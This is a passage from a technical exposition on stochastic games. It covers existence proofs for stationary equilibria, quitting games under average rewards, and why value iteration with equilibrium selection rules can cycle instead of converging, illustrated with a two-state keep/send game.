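| keep, send | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 | Player 2 keeps, and gets 4 instead of 0 in state 2 |

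The last switch leads back to the top row, so the replies chase one another for ever and no deterministic stationary equilibrium exists.

The table also shows that a player whose rival never randomises strictly prefers one action. So if one player does not randomise in equilibrium, neither does the other, and the table rules out such an equilibrium. Both players must therefore randomise, which requires both to be indifferent between their actions.

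Let Player 1 send with probability $p$ and Player 2 with probability $q$. An indifferent Player 1 earns as much as by always keeping, which is $1/(1-\tfrac34) = 4$ in state 1. Sending must also be worth 4, so $\tfrac34 v_1(2) = 4$ and $v_1(2) = 16/3$. Player 2's mixture has to produce that value:

$$\tfrac{16}{3} = q \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot 4 + (1-q)\bigl(3 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{16}{3}\bigr) = 7 - 4q, \qquad\text{so } q = \tfrac{5}{12}.$$

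In the same way, Player 2 earns 4 in state 2 by always keeping, so $v_2(1) = 16/3$, and

$$\tfrac{16}{3} = p\bigl(3 + \tfrac34 \cdot 4\bigr) + (1-p) \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{16}{3} = 4 + 2p, \qquad\text{so } p = \tfrac23.$$

This is the only stationary equilibrium. The two players' values are 4 and 16/3 in state 1, and 16/3 and 4 in state 2. Each player's probability depends on the other player's rewards because it must keep the other player indifferent.

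The players need randomness even though they never move simultaneously and nothing is hidden. But in a zero-sum game with perfect information, both players have optimal strategies that never randomise. The equilibrium is also poor. If Player 1 always sent and Player 2 always kept, the values would be 9 and 6 in state 1 and 12 and 4 in state 2, and neither player would be worse off in either state than in the equilibrium. These strategies are not an equilibrium, though, because Player 2 would gain by sending.

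The game also shows why no selection rule can be continuous. With the equilibrium values as continuation values in the one-shot game in state 1, Player 1 is indifferent between keeping and sending. If state 2 is worth slightly less to Player 1, keeping is the only equilibrium, and Player 2 gets $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{16}{3} = 4$. If it is worth slightly more, sending is the only equilibrium, and Player 2 gets $3 + \tfrac34 \cdot 4 = 6$. The operator therefore jumps by 2 at the tie, whatever the rule selects there, so iterating such operators can miss the equilibrium.

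### Fink's proof

Fink wrote the argument in terms of costs, and it reads the same for rewards. Fix a stationary profile $x$. For any value functions $v = (v_1,\dots,v_n)$, let

$$(T_x v)_i(s) = \max_{a_i} \sum_{a_{-i}} x_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\Bigl( r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(s') \Bigr).$$

For each player $i$, $T_x$ applies the Bellman operator of the MDP that $i$ faces when the others follow $x$. Because the others' strategies are fixed, computing $T_x$ does not require selecting an equilibrium, and $T_x$ is a contraction for the same reason as the Bellman operator of any MDP. Its unique fixed point $\beta(x)$ gives the most that each player can earn from each state when the others follow $x$.

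Let $\varphi(x)$ be the set of profiles $y$ in which every player, at every state, puts probability only on actions that attain the maximum in $(T_x\beta(x))_i(s)$. These are exactly the profiles in which each player's stationary strategy is optimal from every state against $x$. If $x$ belongs to $\varphi(x)$, each player is playing a best reply to the others, so $x$ is a stationary equilibrium. Such an $x$ exists by Kakutani's theorem.

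*Let $K$ be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of $\mathbb{R}^m$. Let $\varphi$ assign to each point of $K$ a nonempty convex subset of $K$, and let its graph be closed, so that if $x^k \to x$, $y^k \to y$ and $y^k \in \varphi(x^k)$ for all $k$, then $y \in \varphi(x)$. Then some $x$ in $K$ belongs to $\varphi(x)$.*

Here $K$ is the set of stationary profiles. A profile consists of one probability distribution for each player and state, so $K$ is compact and convex. The set $\varphi(x)$ is nonempty because a maximum over finitely many actions exists. It is convex because, in any MDP, the stationary policies that are optimal from every state form a convex set.

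It remains to show that the graph is closed, and this is where discounting comes in. Suppose $x^k \to x$. Since $\beta(x^k)$ is the fixed point of $T_{x^k}$ and $\beta(x) = T_x\beta(x)$, the error bound that served as a stopping rule for value iteration gives

$$\|\beta(x^k) - \beta(x)\| \le \frac{\|T_{x^k}\beta(x) - T_x\beta(x)\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a fixed list of values, $T_x$ involves only sums, products and a maximum of finitely many terms, so the right-hand side goes to zero and $\beta$ is continuous. Now let $y^k \in \varphi(x^k)$ converge to $y$. Playing $y^k_i(s)$ against $x^k_{-i}(s)$ in the one-shot game with values $\beta(x^k)$ gives player $i$ exactly $\beta_i(x^k)(s)$. Both sides of this equality converge, so playing $y_i(s)$ against $x_{-i}(s)$ in the game with values $\beta(x)$ gives $\beta_i(x)(s)$. Hence $y \in \varphi(x)$, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

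In the keep/send game a profile is a point $(p,q)$ in a square. Against a Player 2 who sends with probability $q$, Player 1's best value in state 1 is

$$\max\Bigl\{4,\ \frac{36(1-q)}{4+3q}\Bigr\},$$

where 4 comes from always keeping and the fraction from always sending. This value is continuous in $q$, with a kink at $q = 5/12$. The best reply is not continuous. It is $p = 1$ below 5/12, $p = 0$ above it, and any $p$ at all when $q$ is exactly 5/12. Player 2's best reply is $q = 0$ if $p$ is below 2/3, $q = 1$ if $p$ is above it, and anything in between at 2/3. Drawn in the square, the two sets of best replies are step-shaped curves that cross only at $(2/3, 5/12)$. The crossing point lies on the straight segments that join the steps. Without randomisation those segments disappear, and the curves never meet.

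### Takahashi's proof and the version with Brouwer's theorem

Fink's and Takahashi's 1964 papers appeared in the same journal volume. The journal received Fink's in November 1963 and Takahashi's in March 1964. Takahashi cites Fink's paper and describes his own proof as closely related to it, so the two are not strictly independent, although they differ in one step. Takahashi's map takes values $v$ and a profile $x$ and returns $T_xv$ together with the strategies that attain the maximum. A fixed point of this map satisfies $v = T_xv$ and gives an equilibrium, so Takahashi does not need to construct $\beta(x)$.

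But the map has to keep the values inside a bounded set. If rewards never exceed $N$ in size and the game stops after each stage with probability at least $p^0$, Takahashi restricts the values to $[-A, A]$, with $A \ge N/p^0$. One update then gives values of size at most $N + (1-p^0)A \le A$, so they stay in this range. If the game never stopped, no such $A$ would exist.

Sorin shortens the argument further. His one-shot games use the players' values under $x$, which vary continuously with $x$, instead of their best values against $x$. The correspondence sends $x$ to the best replies in those games, and by the one-stage test, a fixed point is an equilibrium. Fink's map and Sorin's can differ at a given profile, but they have the same fixed points.

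Brouwer's theorem, which says that every continuous map from a compact convex subset of $\mathbb{R}^m$ to itself has a fixed point, is enough too. One needs a single-valued map, and Farina adapts the one that Nash used for one-off games. Write $v_i(s)$ for player $i$'s value under $x$, and $Q_i(s,a_i)$ for its expected payoff if it plays $a_i$ once at $s$ while the others follow $x$, and everyone follows $x$ afterwards. Let $g_i(s,a_i)$ be $Q_i(s,a_i) - v_i(s)$ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The map replaces $x$ by

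$$x_i'(a_i \mid s) = \frac{x_i(a_i \mid s) + g_i(s,a_i)}{1 + \sum_{b} g_i(s,b)}.$$

It shifts probability towards actions that would currently give player $i$ more than $v_i(s)$. If both players keep in the keep/send game, Player 1's value is 4, but sending once would give 9. The gain is 5, which raises the probability of sending from 0 to 5/6. Player 2 has nothing to gain, so its strategy does not change.

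The map is continuous in $x$, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At each state $s$, $v_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i(s,a_i)$ over the actions player $i$ uses, so at least one action with positive probability has $Q_i(s,a_i) \le v_i(s)$ and therefore zero gain. The map divides this action's probability by $1 + \sum_b g_i(s,b)$. At a fixed point the probability doesn't change, so all the gains must be 0. No action then has $Q_i(s,a_i) > v_i(s)$ at any state, and the fixed point is an equilibrium by the one-stage test. Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee that iterating the map converges to a fixed point.

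*Noncooperative Stochastic Games* (Sobel, 1971) uses Brouwer's theorem. Rogers had independently reached nearly the same results with Kakutani's theorem, and Sobel judged the Brouwer arguments somewhat simpler. Farina's version of the proof needs little more than Nash's map and the theory of MDPs.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Fink gives each player its own discount factor, and the proof still works because each player's MDP uses only that player's factor. If Player 1's factor in the keep/send game falls to ½ and Player 2's stays at ¾, Player 1's value from always keeping becomes 2, state 2 must be worth 4 to Player 1, and the indifference equation becomes $4 = 5 - 4q$. Player 2 then sends with probability ¼ instead of 5/12, while Player 1 still sends with probability 2/3.

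Fink also remarks that the proof covers games whose players must choose from a closed convex set of strategies. For example, suppose Player 1 may send with probability at most ½. Player 2 then prefers to keep, and Player 1 sends with probability ½. Because Player 2 keeps, Player 1's value in state 1 is 8, twice its value without the limit.

The remark is too general as stated, since Fink allows any closed convex subset of the profiles. A counterexample has one player and two absorbing states, with one action that has a positive payoff only in the first state and another that has a positive payoff only in the second. Requiring the player to use the same mixture in both states is a convex constraint, but no such mixture is optimal from both starting states, so $\varphi(x)$ is empty. The proof works when the constraint applies to each player and each state separately.

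The theorem concerns players who randomise independently. If they could all see a common coin toss before each stage, they could use it to choose among the equilibria of the one-shot game. Any average of equilibrium payoffs would then also be an equilibrium payoff, so the set of these payoffs would be convex, and one could apply Kakutani's theorem directly to values. Fink's proof needs no common coin toss because it uses best replies to a fixed profile, which form a convex set even when the equilibria do not.

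Takahashi proves the theorem for infinite action sets too, provided each set is compact and the rewards and transition probabilities are continuous. Mixed strategies are then probability measures on an infinite set, so the space of profiles has infinitely many dimensions, and Takahashi uses Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem. Without compactness, even an approximate equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins 1. Against any mixed strategy, a player can name a number large enough to win with probability as close to 1 as they like. In an approximate equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability close to 1, which is impossible.

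With countably many states, a profile is an infinite list of distributions, but every sequence of profiles still has a subsequence that converges at each state. To find one, take a subsequence that converges at the first state, then a further subsequence of it that also converges at the second, and so on. Then pick the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on. Fink notes that the proof therefore carries over when rewards are bounded.

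Sorin applies the same diagonal procedure to truncated games, which keep the first $n$ states and replace all the others by a single absorbing state with payoff 0. Each truncated game is finite, so it has a stationary equilibrium. As $n$ grows, these equilibria have a limit point, which is an equilibrium of the full game. This holds because rewards after some late date barely count, and until that date, play from a given state stays within some finite set of states with probability close to 1. Once $n$ is large enough to include that set, the truncated and full games are nearly the same for play starting from that state. The diagonal procedure does not work with uncountably many states.

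### Average rewards

If players care about their long-run average reward per stage instead of a discounted total, values can jump when strategies change slightly. For example, suppose a single player quits with probability $p$ at each stage, and receives 0 per stage before quitting and 1 per stage from then on. The long-run average is 1 for every positive $p$ and 0 at $p = 0$. The discounted payoff, normalized to the scale of a single reward, is $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, which falls smoothly to 0 as $p$ goes to 0. According to *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2020), this discontinuity is the main difficulty in studying games without discounting, because it prevents the use of fixed-point theorems.

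The failure is real. In a game by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, which Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, works through, three players sit in a circle and each chooses at every stage whether to continue or quit. While all continue, everyone gets 0. Once anyone quits, the payoffs are fixed for ever:

- If one player quits alone, it gets 1 per stage, the next player in the circle gets 3, and the previous player gets 0.
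- If two players quit together, the one who comes first in the circle order gets 1, the one right after it gets 0, and the player who continued gets 1.
- If all three quit, everyone gets 0.

Flesch and his co-authors proved that the game has no stationary equilibrium, and a short calculation confirms it. Take one player, and let the next player quit with probability $b$ and the previous one with probability $c$ at each stage. Quitting pays $1-c$, since it pays 1 unless the previous player quits too. Never quitting pays

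$$\frac{3c(1-b) + bc}{b + c - bc}$$

when $b$ and $c$ are not both zero. So a player whose previous neighbour never quits, while the next one sometimes does, prefers to quit at once. In the opposite case it gets 3 by waiting, and never quits.

In a stationary equilibrium, all three players must quit with positive probability. If Player 3 never quits, each possible case leads to a contradiction. If Player 2 sometimes quits, Player 1 quits at once, and then Player 2 does better to wait for ever. If Player 2 never quits but Player 1 sometimes does, Player 3 should quit at once. If nobody quits, any player gains by quitting. By symmetry, the same holds for Players 1 and 2. Quitting is therefore at least as good as waiting for each player, which rearranges to $b \ge 2c + c^2(1-b)$, where $b$ and $c$ are the probabilities that the next and previous players quit. Hence $b \ge 2c$. Writing $x_1$,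 $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the three players' probabilities, we get $x_2 \ge 2x_3 \ge 4x_1 \ge 8x_2$, which is impossible because $x_2 > 0$.

The game does have an equilibrium in Markov strategies. Player 1 quits with probability ½ at the first stage, Player 2 at the second and Player 3 at the third, and the cycle repeats until someone quits. The expected payoffs $g$ satisfy

$$g = \tfrac12(1,3,0) + \tfrac14(0,1,3) + \tfrac18(3,0,1) + \tfrac18 g,$$

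so $g = (1,2,1)$. If Player 1 continues at the first stage, the payoffs from then on are $(1,1,2)$. Player 1 gets 1 either way. Player 2 would get ½ by quitting and expects 2 by continuing. Player 3 gets 1 from either. The later stages repeat the same comparison with the roles shifted.

With discounting, the same game must have a stationary equilibrium, and a symmetric one is easy to find. Let every player quit with probability $x$. Equating the payoffs from quitting and continuing gives

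$$1 - 4x + 2x^2 = \gamma(1-x)^3.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, each player quits with probability about 0.0096 and gets a payoff of about 0.99 on the scale of a single reward. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the payoff approaches 1 and the probability of quitting approaches 0. In the limit nobody ever quits and the average reward is 0, so the limit of the equilibria is not an equilibrium of the limiting game.

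Solan reports that stationary equilibria for average rewards do exist in irreducible games, where play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do. For other games, most research is on a weaker notion, the uniform equilibrium payoff. This is a payoff vector such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, a single strategy profile is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with payoffs within $\varepsilon$ of the vector in all discounted games with sufficiently patient players and all sufficiently long finite-horizon games. The strategies may depend on the whole history.

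It is still unknown whether every finite Markov game has such a payoff. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, calls the question a foundational open problem and lists solved cases, including all two-player games, games with perfect information, and three-player absorbing games, which have only one state that play can leave. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, add a class of absorbing games with any number of players. In these games everyone gets 0 until play leaves the initial state and a positive payoff afterwards.

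Their theorem also has a condition on the joint actions that keep play in the current state. Two of these are linked if they differ in only one player's action. The theorem applies if no connected group of them is a product, meaning a set that contains every combination of some actions for each player. In a quitting game, where each player can only continue or quit and any quit ends the game, the only joint action that keeps play in the current state is for all to continue. This joint action is a product by itself, so the theorem does not cover quitting games.

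Four-player quitting games are also hard for a different reason. For every $\varepsilon$, every three-player quitting game has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium that is either stationary or has at most one player at a time who might quit. *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017) recounts that Solan and Vieille found a four-player game that has $\varepsilon$-equilibria, but none of either form once $\varepsilon$ is small.

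In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) study a more general model, in which the payoffs from stopping vary randomly over time. They prove that every such three-player game has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. For four or more players, their proof requires that the players keep observing enough fresh randomness to replace a public coin. Without that condition, the problem was still open in November 2026.

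## Why repeated Bellman updates can miss a stationary equilibrium that exists

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems prove that a finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, but they don't provide a way to find one. Guessing the values and updating them repeatedly works for a single player, for teams and for two-player zero-sum games. With general payoffs, the updates can cycle forever, even in a game with two states and a single stationary equilibrium.

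### Value iteration with a selection rule

A one-shot game may have several equilibria, so value iteration for general payoffs needs a selection rule, fixed in advance, that picks one equilibrium of every one-shot game. A common rule picks the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Given values $v_n$, let $x_n(s)$ be the equilibrium the rule picks in the one-shot game at $s$, and let $v_{n+1,i}(s)$ be player $i$'s payoff in that equilibrium.

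*If the values $v_n$ converge to $v^*$, then every limit point of the profiles $x_n$ is a stationary equilibrium with values $v^*$.*

For the proof, write $u_i(s,x,v)$ for player $i$'s payoff from $x(s)$ in the one-shot game that $v$ defines at $s$. Since $x_n(s)$ is an equilibrium of the game that $v_n$ defines, every action $a_i$ satisfies

$$u_i\bigl(s,(a_i,x_{n,-i}),v_n\bigr) \le u_i(s,x_n,v_n) = v_{n+1,i}(s).$$

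Take a subsequence along which $x_n$ converges to some $x$. The payoffs are continuous, and both $v_n$ and $v_{n+1}$ converge to $v^*$, so

$$u_i\bigl(s,(a_i,x_{-i}),v^*\bigr) \le u_i(s,x,v^*) = v^*_i(s).$$

The equality implies that $v^*$ is the value function of $x$. Since the inequality makes $x(s)$ an equilibrium of the one-shot game at every state, $x$ is a stationary equilibrium by the one-stage test.

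The proof works even if the selection rule is discontinuous. It uses the closed graph of the equilibrium correspondence, which means that if games converge and their equilibria converge, the limit is an equilibrium of the limiting game. It also requires $v_n$ and $v_{n+1}$ to have the same limit. This holds if the values converge, or under the weaker condition that the gaps $\|v_{n+1}-v_n\|$ go to zero.

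*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) states the same conditional result for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the state is a vector. In some games, the structure guarantees convergence. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) proves that the game it studies has an equilibrium by taking a limit point of repeated Bellman updates. The argument is valid for this game because it has a potential, which turns it into a team game and then into an MDP.

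When an update changes no value by more than $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating from the profile used in that update, by the same argument as for greedy policies in an MDP. Greenwald and colleagues state half this bound, but a player can lose the full amount when choices tie. Suppose a player chooses between a state with reward $\varepsilon$ at every stage and one with reward $-\varepsilon$. Starting from zero values, the first update changes no value by more than $\varepsilon$. The two choices tie in that update, and if the selection rule picks the worse one, the player loses $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

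Even when the values converge, the updates may miss other equilibria. In the market with slumps, holding is an equilibrium of the one-shot game only if a healthy market is worth at least 2 more than a slump. If the values start at zero, both firms cut in the first update, which makes the difference 1. The difference then goes to 0.75, 0.8125 and so on towards 0.8. It never reaches 2, so both firms cut at every update, whatever the selection rule, and the values converge to 3.2 and 2.4. If the values start at 8 and 4 instead, a selection rule that favours holding keeps them there.

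### The keep/send game

In the keep/send game, Player 1 chooses in state 1 and Player 2 in state 2, and in the only stationary equilibrium they send with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12. The discount factor is ¾. Starting from zero, value iteration gives the following, where each pair lists the values of states 1 and 2:

| Update | Player 1, Player 2 | Player 1's values | Player 2's values | Limit for Player 1 | Limit for Player 2 |
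|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep, keep | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (5.19, 8.13) | (2.62, 4.37) |
| 2 | send, keep | (2.25, 5.25) | (3.75, 1.75) | (6.10, 9.10) | (6.28, 4.28) |
| 3 | send, send | (3.9375, 1.6875) | (4.3125, 2.8125) | (6.82, 4.57) | (6.21, 4.71) |
| 4 | keep, send | (3.9531, 2.9531) | (3.2344, 3.2344) | (6.12, 5.12) | (4.66, 4.66) |
| 5 | keep, keep | (3.9648, 5.2148) | (2.4258, 3.4258) | (5.59, 6.84) | (3.49, 4.49) |

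At update 6 both players keep again, and at update 7 Player 1 sends and Player 2 keeps. The choices then repeat every five updates. The last two columns give the limits of the values taken at every fifth update.

To see that the pattern never breaks, note that each choice depends on a single difference. Player 1 keeps if $1 + \tfrac34 v_1(1) > \tfrac34 v_1(2)$, that is, if $g_1 = v_1(2) - v_1(1)$ is below 4/3. In the same way, Player 2 keeps if $g_2 = v_2(1) - v_2(2)$ is below 4/3. After updates 1 to 7, the pair $(g_1,g_2)$ is

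$$(2,-1),\ (3,2),\ (-2.25,\,1.5),\ (-1,0),\ (1.25,-1),\ (2.9375,-1.75),\ (3,2).$$

The pair returns exactly to $(3,2)$, and since it determines the next choices, the cycle continues for ever.

No tie ever occurs along the way, so every selection rule produces the same sequence. Other starting values do not help if the rule breaks ties in favour of one action. An update in which Player 1 sends and Player 2 keeps always sets the pair to $(3,2)$, whatever the values were before. The other three combinations all lead to this one:

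- If both keep, $g_2$ falls to 0 or below and $g_1$ rises at each further update until Player 1 sends.
- If Player 1 keeps and Player 2 sends, the pair becomes $(-1,0)$, and both keep next.
- If both send, $g_1$ becomes negative, so Player 1 keeps next.

At the equilibrium values, both differences are exactly 4/3. Value iteration stays at these values only if its rule breaks the two resulting ties with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12.

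The sequence of values has five limit points, and none of them is the value function of a stationary equilibrium. The proof above fails here because consecutive updates have different limits. For example, keeping in state 1 and sending in state 2 is an equilibrium of the one-shot games defined by the limits in row 3, but its payoffs are the limits in row 4. If the players repeated this profile forever, Player 2's payoff would be zero. Averaging the choices does not recover the equilibrium either, because each player sends in two updates out of five.

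### What the action values leave out

Many learning algorithms store only action values, the payoffs $Q_i(s,a)$ of the one-shot games, and derive the strategies from them. Even correct action values may not determine the equilibrium strategies. In the keep/send equilibrium, keeping and sending both have value 4 for Player 2 in state 2, so every mixture is a best reply, and these values don't identify 5/12 as the probability that keeps Player 1 indifferent.

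Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, turn this into a family of examples. Give Player 1 an extra reward $x$ for sending, and the same extra $x$ whenever Player 2 keeps. For Player 1 to be indifferent in state 1, state 2 must now be worth $\tfrac43(4-x)$ to it. Its action values come out the same as before:

- Sending in state 1 is worth $x + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac43(4-x) = 4$.
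- When Player 2 keeps, Player 1 gets $3 + x + (4-x) = 7$.
- When Player 2 sends, Player 1 gets $\tfrac34 \cdot 4 = 3$.

Player 2's action values do not change either. But Player 1's value in state 2 must equal $7-4q$, where $q$ is the probability that Player 2 sends, so $q = \tfrac{5}{12} + \tfrac{x}{3}$. At $x = 1$, Player 2 sends with probability ¾. For every $x$ between −1 and 7/4, the game has a unique stationary equilibrium, and all these games have the same action values.

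Greenwald and colleagues study two-player, two-state games in which the players take turns, each player has at most two actions, and transitions between states are deterministic. They prove that for every such game with no deterministic stationary equilibrium, there is another game with the same equilibrium action values but a different equilibrium. So no procedure that computes strategies from action values alone can find the equilibrium in both games.

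The result does not cover algorithms that store more than action values. Greenwald and colleagues mention storing the state values too, which is enough in this example because $q = (7 - v_1(2))/4$. An algorithm that knows the rewards can also work out $v_1(2)$ from the action value of sending. The harder problem of getting the values to converge remains.

Nash-Q, the learning algorithm that Hu and Wellman built on this kind of update, does have a convergence theorem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* explains that the theorem assumes either that every one-shot game met during learning has an outcome that is best for everyone, or that every such game has a saddle point. One cannot check this assumption in advance, and it effectively limits the theorem to team-like and zero-sum games.

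Littman's friend-or-foe method always converges because each player treats the other as either a partner or an enemy. In the keep/send game, if the players treat each other as friends, both send, but Player 1 would rather keep. If they treat each other as foes, both keep, but Player 1 would rather send.

### Cyclic equilibria

Update $n$ computes what the players should do with $n$ stages left. Because the updates cycle every five steps, what a player does today in a finite version of the keep/send game depends on the remainder when the number of stages left is divided by five. Play therefore never settles on one rule, however many stages the game has.

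Greenwald and colleagues define a cyclic equilibrium as a finite list of stationary profiles $x^1, \dots, x^k$ that the players repeat in order forever. At every phase $j$ and state $s$, $x^j(s)$ must be an equilibrium of the one-shot game whose continuation values are those of phase $j+1$, with phase 1 following phase $k$. Their version allows correlated equilibria, in which a referee who tracks the phase privately recommends an action to each player.

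The strategies in a cyclic equilibrium are Markov but not stationary. They become stationary if the phase is added to the state, and checking one-stage deviations is then enough to rule out every profitable deviation, including history-dependent ones. Unlike tit-for-tat, the rotation does not depend on the players' actions.

In the keep/send game, the players use the profiles from value iteration in reverse order, playing rows 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 5 again. Once play settles, Player 2 keeps for three stages and then sends, and Player 1 immediately sends back. Over five stages, Player 1 earns 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, while Player 2 earns 1, 1, 1, 0 and 3. If Player 2 sent a stage too early, Player 2 would be stuck in state 1 while Player 1 kept. At every phase, each player gets more in the state it controls than the 4 it would get there in the stationary equilibrium. Player 1 gets at least 5.19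 in state 1, and Player 2 gets at least 4.28 in state 2.

The limit points of the values are therefore the values of one cyclic equilibrium at its five phases. Greenwald and colleagues prove that value iteration with the largest-total rule reaches a cyclic equilibrium from any starting values in every game of the class above. For games in general, it is only guaranteed to reach an approximate one. The values stay in a bounded set, so for some $k$, two of them $k$ updates apart must eventually lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. If the players rotate through the $k$ profiles in between, no player can gain more than $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$ by deviating.

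The length $k$ may be very large. The keep/send game has four values between 0 and 12, and dividing each range into steps of 0.01 gives about $2 \times 10^{12}$ cells. The counting argument therefore allows $k$ to be that large, although the game's actual cycle has length 5.

Cycles can grow long when players are patient. Greenwald and colleagues describe a game in which two players pass the move back and forth until one quits. The first and second players receive 1 and −2 if the first quits, and 2 and −1 if the second quits. The first player waits for the 2 as long as the wait of $m$ stages satisfies $2\gamma^m > 1$, which holds for $m$ up to about $0.69/(1-\gamma)$. The cycle has 4 steps at $\gamma = \tfrac23$, 8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 693,000 at $\gamma = 0.999999$.

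### How often the updates cycle in random games

Greenwald and colleagues tested value iteration on random games with $\gamma = 0.75$. Each reward was a random integer from 0 to 99, and each joint action led to one randomly chosen next state. They ran 1,000 updates per game and counted the values as converged if the last update changed no value by more than 0.0001. They counted the values as cycling if, for some $k$ up to 100, the last $k$ sets of values matched the previous $k$ to the same accuracy.

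The first batch consisted of 36,000 two-player games in which the players controlled alternate states, with 1,000 games for each combination of 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions. In the worst combinations, value iteration failed to converge to a stationary equilibrium in roughly a tenth of the games. Of the games where it failed, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, like the keep/send game, and the rest had one that value iteration missed. In 99.99% of all the games, the values settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps, counting a stationary equilibrium as a cycle of one step.

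In the second batch, both players had two or three actions in every state. The eight update rules tested included friend-or-foe and five that select correlated equilibria. In 26% of the games with 10 states and 3 actions, none of the eight converged to a stationary equilibrium. Failures became more common as the number of states grew, since a cycle on a few states is enough to stop the whole game from converging. The largest-total rule still reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time.

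These games are small, with deterministic transitions and fairly impatient players. Judging by the passing game, a limit of 100 steps would probably catch far fewer cycles at $\gamma$ near 1. The same researchers also found cycles in a model of competing pricing programs, so cycling is not confined to random games. In 2005, Greenwald and colleagues left open whether value iteration always converges to a cyclic equilibrium.

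### Monotone operators

Value iteration does converge if raising the continuation values never lowers the resulting payoffs. For example, we can change the slump market so that a slump is permanent and worth 0, and let a healthy market be worth $h$. If $h \ge 2$, both firms holding is an equilibrium of the one-shot game and pays $4 + h/2$. Both firms cutting is always an equilibrium and pays 2. The operator that picks the best equilibrium still jumps from 2 to 5 at $h = 2$, but its value never falls as $h$ rises.

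No stationary equilibrium can be worth more than $5/(1-\tfrac12) = 10$. Starting from 10, the best-equilibrium operator gives 9, 8.5, 8.25, ..., converging to 8. Starting from 0, the worst-equilibrium operator gives 2 and stays there. A bounded sequence that only falls or only rises must converge, and by the limit-point theorem, its limit is the value of a stationary equilibrium.

The values of all other stationary equilibria lie between these two limits. If a stationary equilibrium is worth $w$, then $w$ is an equilibrium payoff of the one-shot game with continuation value $w$, so it is at most the best-equilibrium operator's value at $w$. Because the operator is monotone, $w$ never exceeds the decreasing iterates that start at 10. This game has a third stationary equilibrium, worth 4, in which each firm holds with probability 2/3.

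Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014), in *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, prove this for a large class of games, including some with a continuum of states. They assume that a higher action by one player raises the others' payoffs and makes higher actions more worthwhile for them. They also assume that actions affect only the probability that the game continues, and that higher actions raise it. If the game continues, the next state is drawn from distributions that do not depend on the actions. Otherwise, the game enters an absorbing state where everyone gets 0. Under these conditions, the iterates from above converge to the greatest stationary equilibrium and those from below to the least.

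In the leading example, two partners each decide every period whether to work or quit, after seeing the returns they would get from working together. A partner who works alone loses 0.8, and one who quits while the other works gains 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two sequences of values converge to different equilibria.

The second condition is harder to satisfy. Monotonicity fails in the original slump market, where a slump has a value of its own and the market can recover. If a healthy market is worth 8 and a slump 4, holding is an equilibrium with a payoff of 8. If the slump's value rises to 7, cutting becomes the only equilibrium, with a payoff of 5.5. Monotonicity fails for a similar reason in the keep/send game, where raising Player 1's value of state 1 can make Player 1 keep instead of send, which hurts Player 2.

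### Changing what happens in the one-shot game

Another approach is to replace the Nash equilibrium at each state with a better-behaved solution. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) has one player commit to an action before the other replies, and derives error bounds for the resulting updates. Commitment does not guarantee convergence in every game. In the keep/send game, only one player has a choice in each state, so the order of moves makes no difference and the updates go through the same five steps.

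*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) replaces perfectly rational players with risk-averse players who choose better actions more often, but not always. Its updates converge to a unique fixed point. The strategies at that point are an equilibrium for these players, but generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

### When correlated play reduces to a Nash equilibrium

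For some games with many players, it is enough to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a common device draws the joint action and no player gains by ignoring the device while the others follow it. Such equilibria are easier to find at a single state than Nash equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player draws independently from its own marginal of the device's distribution, the result is a Nash equilibrium. This is known as equilibrium collapse.

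In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, Kalogiannis and Panageas prove that collapse also holds for certain games on networks. In each state of these games, every player's reward is a sum of terms that each involve only that player and one neighbour, and all the players' rewards add up to zero. A single player controls the transitions in each state, but that player can vary from state to state.

A short argument covers the exact case. Let $\sigma$ be a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the device's distribution depends only on the state and possibly the date, and let $\pi$ be the profile in which players draw independently from their parts of $\sigma$. Let $w_i(s)$ be the most that player $i$ can earn from $s$ by ignoring the device. In each state, a deviator's reward is a sum of terms that involve one other player at a time, and the transition depends on one player only. It therefore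 makes no difference to a deviator whether the others' actions are correlated, and $w_i(s)$ is also player $i$'s best payoff against $\pi$. Writing $v_i^\sigma$ and $v_i^\pi$ for the players' values,

$$\sum_i w_i(s) \le \sum_i v^\sigma_i(s) = 0 = \sum_i v^\pi_i(s).$$

But $w_i(s) \ge v_i^\pi(s)$ for every player, since following $\pi$ is one of the options. All these inequalities are therefore equalities, so no player can gain by deviating from $\pi$.

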